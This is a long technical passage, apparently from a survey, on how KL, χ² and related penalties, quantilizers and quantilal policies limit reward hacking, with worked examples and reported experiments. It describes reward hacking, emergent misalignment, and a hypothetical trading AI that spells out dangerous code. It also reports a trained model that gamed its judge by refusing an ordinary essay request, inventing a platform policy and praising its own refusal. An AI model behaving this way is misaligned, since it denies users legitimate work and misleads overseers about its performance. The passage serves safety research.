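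In glucose control, most of the benefit came from comparing occupancy measures instead of actions, and replacing KL with χ² added much less. In the pandemic task, a version that compared only the states visited did better with KL (−10.24) than with χ² (−10.68). For language models, the advantage of χ² was small compared with the variation between runs.

The researchers chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true reward, which designers normally can't do. χ² and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights, so a designer who had to guess might benefit from them more than the table suggests. But the researchers reported average true reward, not the frequency of rare harms, so their results don't test the large differences in the worst-case table.

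### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

A model can also exploit errors that come from having too few preference comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study training on a fixed set of human comparisons between pairs of responses sampled from the reference. They start from Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on these comparisons without a separate reward model. The method treats β ln(P(a)/Q(a)) as the model's implicit reward for a response, and adjusts the model until these rewards fit people's choices.

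χ² preference optimization changes one line of the program, replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This combines a χ² penalty with a KL penalty, so a response needs much stronger support from the data to become much likelier than it is under the reference.

The theory uses a coverage coefficient, the average of P(a)/Q(a) under the policy, which equals χ² plus one. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, it is 100. The coefficient is high when the reference seldom produces responses that the policy produces often, and the data then contain few comparisons involving those responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data their method needs to nearly match a given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient. The trained model is also never much worse than the reference. Methods without this kind of caution may need data that cover every policy the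 model could represent, including bad ones. Huang and colleagues also prove that KL regularization is too weak to avoid this requirement in general.

The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow a true reward with a known range. It therefore protects against confident conclusions from little data, but not against harms that the people comparing responses fail to notice. Huang and colleagues show that no method can achieve the same guarantee when preferences don't come from a single reward.

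KL, χ² and total variation are all f-divergences, measures that average some function of the ratio under the reference. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes KL as not robust enough for language-model training, and cites 2025 work in which a mixed χ² penalty limited over-optimization better than reverse KL.

### Training against the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* improves on the correlation bound. It considers every true reward with the assumed correlation r and calculates exactly how badly a policy does under the worst of them. In standard deviations of the true reward, the guaranteed gain is

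r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This is sharper than the earlier bound. In the example with r = 0.8, the guarantee for a quantilizer with q = 0.3 rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and the possible loss at q = 0.01 shrinks from 4.1 to 3.6. The sharper formula also changes which policy maximizes the guarantee. But it doesn't show that any additional policy beats the reference, because both formulas reach zero at the same point, when the squared proxy gain equals (1 − r²)χ².

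In the traffic simulation, the new method's policy had a worst case of −268 standard deviations, compared with −19,600 for the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. But its actual true reward was lower, at 12.7 standard deviations above the reference instead of 16.9. For language models, the worst case improved from −1.84 to −0.10, but the actual gain fell from 8.3 to 5.4.

These worst cases are less reassuring than they look in the comparison, because they are all below zero. The reference scores zero on this scale whatever the true reward is, so copying it exactly would give a better worst case than any of these policies. A perfect optimizer of the guarantee would never choose a policy whose worst case is below zero, so the trained policies are still far from the theoretical solution.

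Part of the difficulty comes from the discriminator. When the researchers trained it more thoroughly for the older method, the traffic policy spent about half as much of its time in situations the reference never visited, and the worst case improved to −13,500. The correlation does not constrain the true reward in those unvisited situations, so the reward there can be arbitrarily bad, and the reported worst cases exclude them.

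The method also needs a value for r, which the paper gives no principled way to choose. The researchers tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. They suggest that designers could estimate r by obtaining the true reward for a sample of cases and calculating a confidence interval. That would work for ordinary errors, but a sample could easily miss the one-in-a-million act that eliminates the correlation.

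### What the designers would have to know

Each of these bounds depends on some fact about hidden costs under the reference. In the factory example, managers disconnect the safety systems 0.1% of the time, at a cost of 500, and the average hidden cost is 1.05. Suppose the owners know only that an optimizer is as far from the managers as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The table shows the bound on the optimizer's expected hidden cost under each measure. The last column shows what the owners would calculate if they had never seen anyone disconnect the safety systems. If they watched 500 decisions, there is about a 61% chance that they would never see it happen.

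| Limit | Bound on expected hidden cost | Correct value | Value without the rare act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 10 | 10 × the average cost | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| χ² of 9 | average + 3 × the standard deviation | 48.6 | 4.6 |
| KL of 2.3 nats | lowest value of (2.3 + ln E[exp(λc)])/λ for λ > 0 | 216 | 4.8 |
| Total variation of 0.9 | average + 0.9 × the largest cost | 451 | 5.1 |

Here E[exp(λc)] is the average of exp(λc) under the reference, and this average depends strongly on the most harmful acts. The rare act contributes about half of the average of c but 99% of its variance, so missing it distorts the χ² bound much more than the ratio bound.

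The quantilizer's actual expected cost is 6.95, higher than every value in the last column, so owners who relied on their observations would underestimate it with any of the four measures. The ratio bound would be too low by a factor of about 2, the χ² bound by a factor of 10, the KL bound by 45 and the total variation bound by almost 90.

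## Does closeness survive a long sequence of decisions?

The bounds so far apply to a single decision, such as one plan for cutting the electricity bill or one complete response. An agent that runs a factory or writes a long program makes thousands of decisions, and a tight limit on each one can still allow the whole sequence to end up very far from the reference distribution.

### How limits compound

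If a policy may make every action up to 1/q times likelier than the reference does, then over T steps it may make a particular sequence of actions up to

(1/q)^T

times likelier. With q = 0.1, that factor is ten billion after ten steps. Gentler limits have the same problem, only later. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token may be at most 1% likelier than under the reference, a text of 1,000 tokens can still be about 21,000 times likelier.

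The KL divergence over a whole sequence is the sum, not the product, of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that the policy itself produces. Developers rely on this when they fine-tune language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while the training program spreads the KL penalty across the tokens.

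A limit averaging 0.01 nats per token becomes loose over a long sequence. If a harm has a one in 10,000 chance under the reference distribution, the limit allows it a probability of at most about 0.4% over a single token. Over 100 tokens the limit adds up to 1 nat, which allows 15.5%, and after about 920 tokens the harm can be certain. A designer therefore has to set the limit for the whole sequence, and a fixed total allows less divergence per step as the sequence gets longer.

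### One quantilizer or many

Taylor illustrates the problem with two independent games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The reference picks each number uniformly at random.

Quantilizing each game separately at q = 0.125 picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. The reference picks both numbers from that range one time in 64, so if all the hidden cost lies there, the expected cost is 64 times the reference's. Quantilizing the pair as one decision at q = 0.125 instead picks at random from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These pairs form a triangle with an area of one eighth, so the expected cost is at most 8 times the reference's.

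The cautious version scores 1.67 on average, compared with 1.875 for two separate quantilizers and 1 for the reference. With only two games, most of this difference comes from how hard each version selects. Two separate quantilizers with q = 0.354 would also have a joint factor of 8, and they would score almost as much as the cautious version, about 1.65. Over many games, however, it matters a lot whether the agent selects game by game or all at once:

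| Policy over 100 games | Average total score | Largest factor for any sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50 | 1 |
| Top 10% in each game | 95 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Top 97.7% in each game | 51.1 | 10 |
| Top 10% of whole sequences | 55.1 | 10 |

Selecting whole sequences gains about four times as much as selecting game by game, with the same guarantee. It can also be easy. Someone who can generate and score ten complete sequences can keep the best one, which is best-of-10 applied to sequences. This works for a finished text or a plan in a simulator, but not when the world responds along the way, because the agent can't see how each sequence would turn out before it acts. In that case, as Carey notes, the "action" in Taylor's theorem has to be an entire policy.

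But a factor small enough to be safe over the whole sequence leaves little room for improvement at each step. In the table, such a factor raises the average score per game from 0.50 to 0.55, while careless selection raises it to 0.95. People almost never complete a task that requires their best work a hundred times in a row, so no small factor can make success likely.

### When costs add up across decisions

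Quantilizing each decision separately would be acceptable if the total harm were the sum of the harms of the individual decisions. Suppose the total harm in the two games is c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂). The quantilizer's expected harm in each game is at most 1/q times the reference's, so the same is true of the total. The factor is 8 instead of 64, and it would still be 8 after a thousand games.

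Taylor's share-trading example shows what this assumption can miss. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the reference does either with equal probability. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, it runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI chooses its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, the other computer will launch it.

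Each of these trades is ordinary, and each is at most twice as likely as under the reference. If harm were additive across trades, the AI's expected harm would be at most twice the reference's. But the reference would produce this exact file with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000. The harm comes from the trades together, so no per-trade cost function can represent it, and a check based on such functions would approve the AI. A KL limit on the whole sequence would reject it, because a million choices at ln 2 nats each add up to about 693,000 nats.

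Taylor doesn't expect a quantilizer to spell out a program by accident. An agent that ranks each trade by that trade's profit has no reason to do so. The danger is greater if the agent ranks trades by their effect on its final balance and running the program would increase that balance. If each trade offers two equally likely options and q = 0.5, the quantilizer always takes the better one, so over a million trades it is a maximizer.

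Taylor leaves open what assumption about costs would allow separate quantilization but exclude the trading AI. One candidate is that each harm depends on at most k decisions. If the reference makes its decisions independently, the total expected cost is then at most (1/q)^k times the reference's, however long the sequence. With q = 0.1 and k = 2, the factor is 100. But designers would have to know k, and a computer program or a long con can depend on thousands of small choices.

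### Quantilal policies

When decisions have lasting effects, limiting how much more likely each action can become may not prevent a large increase in harm, even if total harm is the sum of the harm at each step. Suppose an operator is equally likely to move a boiler's pressure up or down one notch each hour, and the boiler bursts if the pressure rises ten hours in a row. The operator bursts it in one out of 1,024 ten-hour shifts. An optimizer that may double the probability of each action can raise the pressure every hour and burst it every time. All the harm comes from one state, the burst boiler, which the optimizer reaches 1,024 times as often as the operator. The limit therefore has to apply to how often the optimizer reaches each state instead of to its actions, as in the occupancy-based penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues.

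Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal policy makes this change to the quantilizer. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, meaning that there are finitely many states and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The designers know these probabilities, the proxy reward u(s) of each state and how often the reference visits it, but they don't know its hidden cost c(s).

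Let d_P(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let d_Q(s) be the same for the reference. As in the single-decision game, an adversary assigns hidden costs that average at most k under the reference, and does best by putting the entire cost on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. The designer's guaranteed score is therefore

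Σ d_P(s) u(s) − k max d_P(s)/d_Q(s).

A policy that ever enters a state the reference never visits has no guarantee, because an adversary can make that state arbitrarily bad.

For example, a delivery robot might spend each day on one of three routes, which human drivers use 10%, 10% and 80% of the time. The routes have proxy rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and k is 0.5.

| Robot's policy | Average proxy reward | Largest factor | Guaranteed score |
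|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the drivers | 1.9 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Always take the best route | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Split evenly between the best two | 9.5 | 5 | 7 |

The even split is best, so the robot should choose between the two routes at random. More generally, if later steps are discounted at a constant rate, some quantilal policy is stationary, meaning its action probabilities depend only on the current state. This policy usually has to be random, whereas an ordinary maximizer never needs to be.

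An agent can't choose freely how to divide its time between states, because it may have to pass through one to reach another, so there is no simple recipe like "sample from the top tenth". Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, instead finds the policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The program solves for the share of time spent on each combination of state and action. One set of constraints makes the flow into each state match the flow out of it, and another includes one possible attack by the adversary for each state. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilal control is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

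The guarantee also holds over long horizons. With a stationary reference, the guaranteed score converges as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. However, the protection depends on the state including everything the harm depends on. If the state in the trading example is only the share price, the policy can spell out the program without visiting unusual states. If the state includes the full record of trades, a limit on state visits catches the program, but there are more than 2^1,000,000 states and no computer could solve the linear program. Language models resemble the second case because their state is all the text so far, so a limit on state visits is a limit on whole texts.

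### When the reward signal is false

Everitt and colleagues also apply quantilizing to states, but to protect an agent from false rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the agent explores until it has seen every state, then randomly picks one whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there.

Suppose that at most 0.1% of states give false rewards. The proof also assumes that at least half of all states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. The best threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 3.2% of states pass it. Even if all the states with false rewards pass, the agent picks one of them at most 3.2% of the time. Its average true reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

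The failure rate has risen from 0.1% to at most 3.2%, a factor of 32, as the ratio bound gives for q = 0.032. It doesn't grow over time because the agent makes only one random choice. If the agent chose a new state every day, its average reward would be the same, but after 100 days it could have a 96% chance of having visited at least one false state. That matters greatly if one visit is a disaster, but not if false states only waste time. The design would be unsuitable where one visit is a disaster anyway, because the agent visits every state while exploring.

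Most agents can't collect reward by staying in one state, so they have to choose between policies, or ways of behaving. Sampling from the highest-scoring policies doesn't work, because if many routes lead to one state with a falsely high reward, most of those policies may be different ways of reaching it. Everitt and colleagues therefore assign each policy a separate group of states that supplies its reward, and have the agent choose a policy with probability proportional to the size of its group. This favors policies that earn reward in many states, which are less likely to depend on false readings. The method is only theoretical, because the agent would first have to estimate the value of every stationary policy.

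They tested the simpler idea on a small grid. It had one false tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that maximizes the observed reward, and the softmax version chooses more randomly. The last column shows what an even choice between the goal tiles and the false tile would earn.

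| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, three thresholds | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer did about as well as theory predicts. With one goal tile, it did worse than an even choice would have at every threshold, and much worse at the two higher ones, so those agents can't have been choosing evenly. Individual runs also varied widely because an agent that picked the false tile stayed on it.

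### A reference that moves

All these results measure distance from a fixed reference. Many training methods instead limit how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms for training language models, in this way. Limiting each update stabilizes training but doesn't keep the policy close to where it started.

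Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, give a simple case. Let the policy be a bell curve of fixed width whose centre moves by the same vector v at every update. Each update has a KL divergence of ‖v‖²/2 from the policy before it. After K updates, the divergence from the original is

K²‖v‖²/2.

At 0.01 nats per update, the individual steps of 1,000 updates sum to 10 nats, but the final policy is 10,000 nats from the original. The growth is quadratic because all the steps go in the same direction. Steps in random directions would end only about 10 nats away on average. A proxy reward supplies a consistent direction, so optimization tends to produce quadratic growth. The divergence from the original stays bounded if the steps shrink fast enough. If each step were half as long as the last, the policy would never be more than 0.04 nats from the original.

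The same thing happens with a KL penalty if developers periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every round reaches its exact optimum, t rounds with penalty weight β give the same policy as one round with weight β/t. The table applies this to the earlier example of a language model with one hack, using β = 5.

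| Round | Equivalent β | Hack | KL from previous round (nats) | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.07% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5% | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 3.6% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 21% | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 65% | 0.46 | 5.4 |

Each of the five rounds moves the model by at most half a nat, and together these moves add up to about 0.7 nats. But the final model is 5.4 nats from the original and hacks most of the time. By the tenth round, it would hack more than 99.9% of the time.

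Huang and colleagues recommend these resets because they make training more efficient. With a fixed reference, the penalty has to be weak for the model to come close to the highest reward. In their theoretical example, training under such a weak penalty first drives the best response's probability to almost nothing, even while the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. Frequent resets allow a strong penalty in each round, which keeps training well-behaved, and the model still approaches the highest reward. This is an advantage if the reward is right, but their theorem also guarantees efficient progress towards a hack if that is the highest-scoring response.

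PPO's usual safeguard is weaker than a KL limit on each update. Once an update has raised an action's probability by a set proportion, often 20%, PPO stops rewarding further increases. The probability can still rise past that threshold, because changes that favour other actions can also raise it. Even if 20% were a strict limit on each update, 50 updates could make an action 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100 times more likely, enough to raise the probability of a harmful action from 1 in 10,000 to 91%.

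Lu and colleagues also observed drift in robots. They froze a robot-control model and trained a small network to choose the noise that the model turns into movements. Noise drawn from a standard bell curve reproduces the original behaviour. One algorithm rewarded varied noise but didn't penalize its average for moving away from zero. In simulation, removing a cap on the noise let the average drift further and cut the best success rate from 93.4% to 32.0%. On a real robot, with a cap of five standard deviations, the noise approached the cap and the arm hit the table unexpectedly. A single incident doesn't establish the cause, and Lu and colleagues stress that no limit of this kind guarantees safe forces or prevents collisions.

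A developer can use both kinds of limit at once, with a moving reference to keep each update small and a fixed one to limit the total change. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) does this for image generators. According to the paper, the risk of reward hacking rises as the moving reference drifts away from the pretrained model, so the method adds a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. But a large penalty slows learning.

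## Do KL penalties stop reward hacking in practice?

A rare hack can become common despite a KL penalty, but the formulas don't show how often this happens in real training. Researchers have tested the penalty mainly on small language models, and they have usually measured average quality instead of the frequency of rare harms. The penalty helped most when the proxy was easy to exploit. In several other tests it made no measurable difference, and in a few it made the model worse.

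### A gold model in place of people

Having people judge every response an optimizer produces would cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

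The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d(A − B d)

reinforcement learning: d(A − B ln d)

A and B are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The gold score falls back to the original model's level at four times the KL divergence of the peak under best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to N = 60,000.

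Gao and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error were independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward would always rise with the proxy. Since the true reward fell instead, the proxies must have had a different kind of error. This would fit Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that errors depend on the quality of the response.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold score at any given KL distance stayed the same, while the proxy score at that distance went up. The penalty only made the model settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would have. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

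A penalty that works like early stopping still has some use, because a developer can leave training running without passing the peak. But choosing the right weight takes the same knowledge as choosing the right moment to stop, and without a gold model the developer doesn't have that knowledge.

The experiment also showed that KL distance is a poor way to compare different optimizers. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal.

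### How large a budget the data supports

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the proxy comes from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is then at most

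σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two limits. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL budget of K nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of n normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln n) above the average, so the comparisons can't be used to identify a response more than about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above it. Once K exceeds ln(2pM), a larger budget brings no further guaranteed benefit and gives the optimizer more room to exploit errors.

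The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results across tests that used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

The useful KL budget grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If one response in 1,000 is relevant to a prompt, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats, and three million support about 8.7. Ten times as much data raises the upper bound on the gain by only about 17%.

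A budget that is sensible for average quality can be far too loose for rare harms. At 6.4 nats, the two-outcome formula allows a harm with a reference probability of one in 10,000 to reach about 76%. More preference data would justify a larger budget, which would limit harm even less. Assuming that rewards are normally distributed also excludes the rare disasters that matter most for safety.

### A sweep that found no benefit

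Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with newer systems. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then trained language models to maximize the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the trained models soon received nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from the gold judge fell sharply.

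The researchers then added a KL penalty to the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The model hacked the judge in much the same way at every weight, so they left the penalty out of their other runs.

These weights may have been too small to matter. The training algorithm, GRPO, rescales the rewards in each group of sampled responses to a standard deviation of one. On that scale, as in Ziegler and colleagues' summarizing tasks, even a weight of 0.1 hardly restrains the best policy. The sweep is good evidence against penalties of this size, but it doesn't show whether a weight of 1 or 5 would have stopped the hacking, or how much it would have hurt performance.

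Another result from the same experiments gives some reason to doubt gold scores in general. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models also scored well with the gold judge, but one did so by cheating. When asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, invented a platform policy that forbids essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response full marks. The same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

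An ordinary Llama model would rarely answer this way, so a strong KL penalty should discourage it. Liu and colleagues tested the penalty only with the non-reasoning judges. But their result means that a rising gold score is not always an improvement, because the optimizer may have exploited errors in the gold model as well.

### Where a penalty helped

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report the clearest benefit in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on chat and mathematics tasks. For chat, the table gives the percentage of comparisons the model won against a set of reference answers, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. For mathematics, it gives the percentage of school-level problems the model solved. The proxy for mathematics was either a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format,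 or a small language model that was given the correct solution and judged the answer.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
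| Mathematics, fixed rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

With a model as judge and no penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Unpenalized models learned to produce extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded, instead of correct answers. A KL penalty prevented this collapse and raised accuracy to 55.5%. With the fixed rule, which is harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one.

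This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues. The mathematics results come from the end of training, so a penalty that only stops the model earlier would look very good beside a run in which the model kept hacking. The chat results are harder to explain this way, because all the chat runs used early stopping and the penalty still added between four and nine points. The researchers also searched for the best strength of each method at each model size, so developers who had to guess it would probably gain less.

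These results are again averages. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, KL penalties also prevented a collapse in average true reward, but neither set of experiments measured harms as rare as one in 10,000.

A KL penalty can also keep training stable, which is separate from preventing reward hacking. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO and no penalty got worse over time when rewards were rare. The penalty measured distance from the recent version of the model that had generated the training data. It kept that data relevant to the current model but did not hold the model near any trusted behaviour.

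### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A KL penalty towards the original model seems well suited to this problem, because the unwanted changes lie outside the task the developer is training the model on.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this idea by Soligo and colleagues. The penalty suppressed the broader misbehaviour, but the misalignment spread after very little training without it. That is a serious weakness for models whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune, and for developers who train in several stages and apply the penalty in only some of them.

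*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar penalty to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. The penalty weakens during training, and the paper examines how its timing and strength affect the trade-off between suppressing the trait and learning the task. Soligo and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about such schedules, because they protect the last steps of training least.

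### Limiting distance without choosing a direction

A KL penalty treats a change for the better and an equally large change for the worse in the same way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what follows when an automatic checker, or verifier, gives a reward of 1 to some wrong answers as well as to all correct ones. If training starts at the reference and the verifier accepts a fraction v of its answers, then under their idealized model of training

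KL(policy‖reference) ≤ (1 − v)/β,

and the probability of an accepted wrong answer can change by at most √(KL/2). With v = 0.3 and β = 10, the KL divergence stays below 0.07 nats and the change below 19 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the first formula allows 7 nats and the second gives no limit at all. Either way, the change may be an increase or a decrease.

The researchers also prove that no method that relies only on the verifier's verdicts can guarantee that training moves in the right direction. Suppose the verifier accepts exactly the same answers in two worlds, but the correct and wrong answers among them are swapped. The rewards, the penalty and the training are then identical in both worlds, so if training makes wrong answers rarer in the first, it makes correct answers rarer in the second. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because it contains no information about which accepted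 answers are correct.

People can supply that information by auditing some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use these audits to make wrong answers less likely, and remove the part of this correction that would slow the growth in accepted answers. They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a misleading hint that made cheating easy. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When a quarter of the accepted answers were audited, 95.2% were correct. The experiment used error-free audits, but real audits would contain mistakes.

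A KL penalty can even hinder an improvement that training would have made without it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network to multiply single digits. The verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each of 64 problems, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

When only one of the 64 problems accepted a given wrong answer, training made the hack rarer, cutting the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. Training penalized that answer on the other 63 problems, which made it less likely on all 64 because the same network parameters produce the answers to every problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, training did not penalize it on any of them. The share then rose only slightly on average under the main training method, but by 66 percentage points under GRPO.

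The optimum of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so correct and wrong ones stay in the same proportions as under the reference. When Li and colleagues raised β to 0.3 where each hack worked on one problem, the reduction in hacking disappeared and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. The same pull towards the reference should help when training would otherwise spread a hack. The network has only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the hacks in its training data, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large models.

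Some newer methods try to control the direction in which the model moves away from the reference, as well as the distance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that suppresses updates that depend on unreliable judgments by the reward model. On a summarizing task, the method reached a higher peak gold score than any KL penalty in the comparison, at a moderate distance from the reference. Heavier KL penalties kept the model closer but left it less room to find better summaries.

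### Why resetting the reference can help

In theory, k rounds of training with resets are equivalent to one round with a penalty k times weaker, so resets should encourage hacking.

Ackermann and colleagues derive the same equivalence, but their experimental results don't match it. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and scored them with a gold model. Resetting the reference gave a higher gold score than any fixed penalty weight, including the weaker ones that should have been equivalent. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model won 78.1% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 62.2% with the best fixed penalty. A 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family won 68.5% with a fixed penalty. But the larger of two Qwen models gained nothing from resets on this task, and in the chat task resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty or somewhat worse.

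The equivalence holds only at exact optima, which real training never quite reaches. The researchers think the path training takes matters. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient (how strongly the average proxy reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters) became large. With longer training, the gradient shrank and the reward model's judgments of the current responses became more accurate.

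Their explanation is that reward hacks are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward. A judge might give full marks to a wrong answer with one odd piece of formatting and low marks to the same answer without it. Very similar answers should be about equally good, so a large jump in reward between them probably reflects an error in the proxy. A model that settles where the proxy reward is flat is less likely to depend on such errors.

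If this is right, designers can aim for flatness directly. Gradient regularization maximizes

average proxy reward − γ ‖gradient‖²,

where γ sets the weight of the second term. The training program estimates the extra term by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again. This takes little extra time, because writing the responses takes far longer than updating the model. The method needs no reference, and in the table above it beat the KL penalty in all seven comparisons.

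But gradient regularization doesn't replace the guarantee that a reference can provide. A flat region of the proxy can also be wrong, as the researchers acknowledge, and their theory assumes continuous actions, while language models choose discrete tokens. Moya and colleagues point out that if a verifier accepts everything, the gradient is zero everywhere, so the method has no effect however many answers are wrong. In one of their simulations, gradient regularization let accepted errors become more common. The evidence supports using the method to get better average results from a flawed proxy, but the method puts no limit on how much likelier a rare harm may become.

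### Setting the weight from a few checked answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the balance between reference and proxy when it answers. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, choose responses with probabilities proportional to

Q(a)^s exp(t u(a)).

When s = 1 and t = 1/β, this is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. A larger s favours the responses that are already most likely under the reference, and a larger t gives the proxy more weight. The researchers choose s and t to maximize the true reward on a small set of questions with known answers.

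The test used multiple-choice science questions, with 200 for setting the weights and about 4,000 others for evaluation. The model alone got 63.4% right. It was then paired with artificial proxies that had different error rates. The calibration relied almost entirely on the proxy when it was accurate, and gave the reference more weight as the proxy became less reliable. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, the best t was negative, so the method counted the proxy's preference for an answer as evidence against that answer.

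Using a few checked answers to set the strength of the optimization addresses the problem that Gao and colleagues' result leaves open. But a check of 200 questions would probably miss an error that affects one in 10,000.

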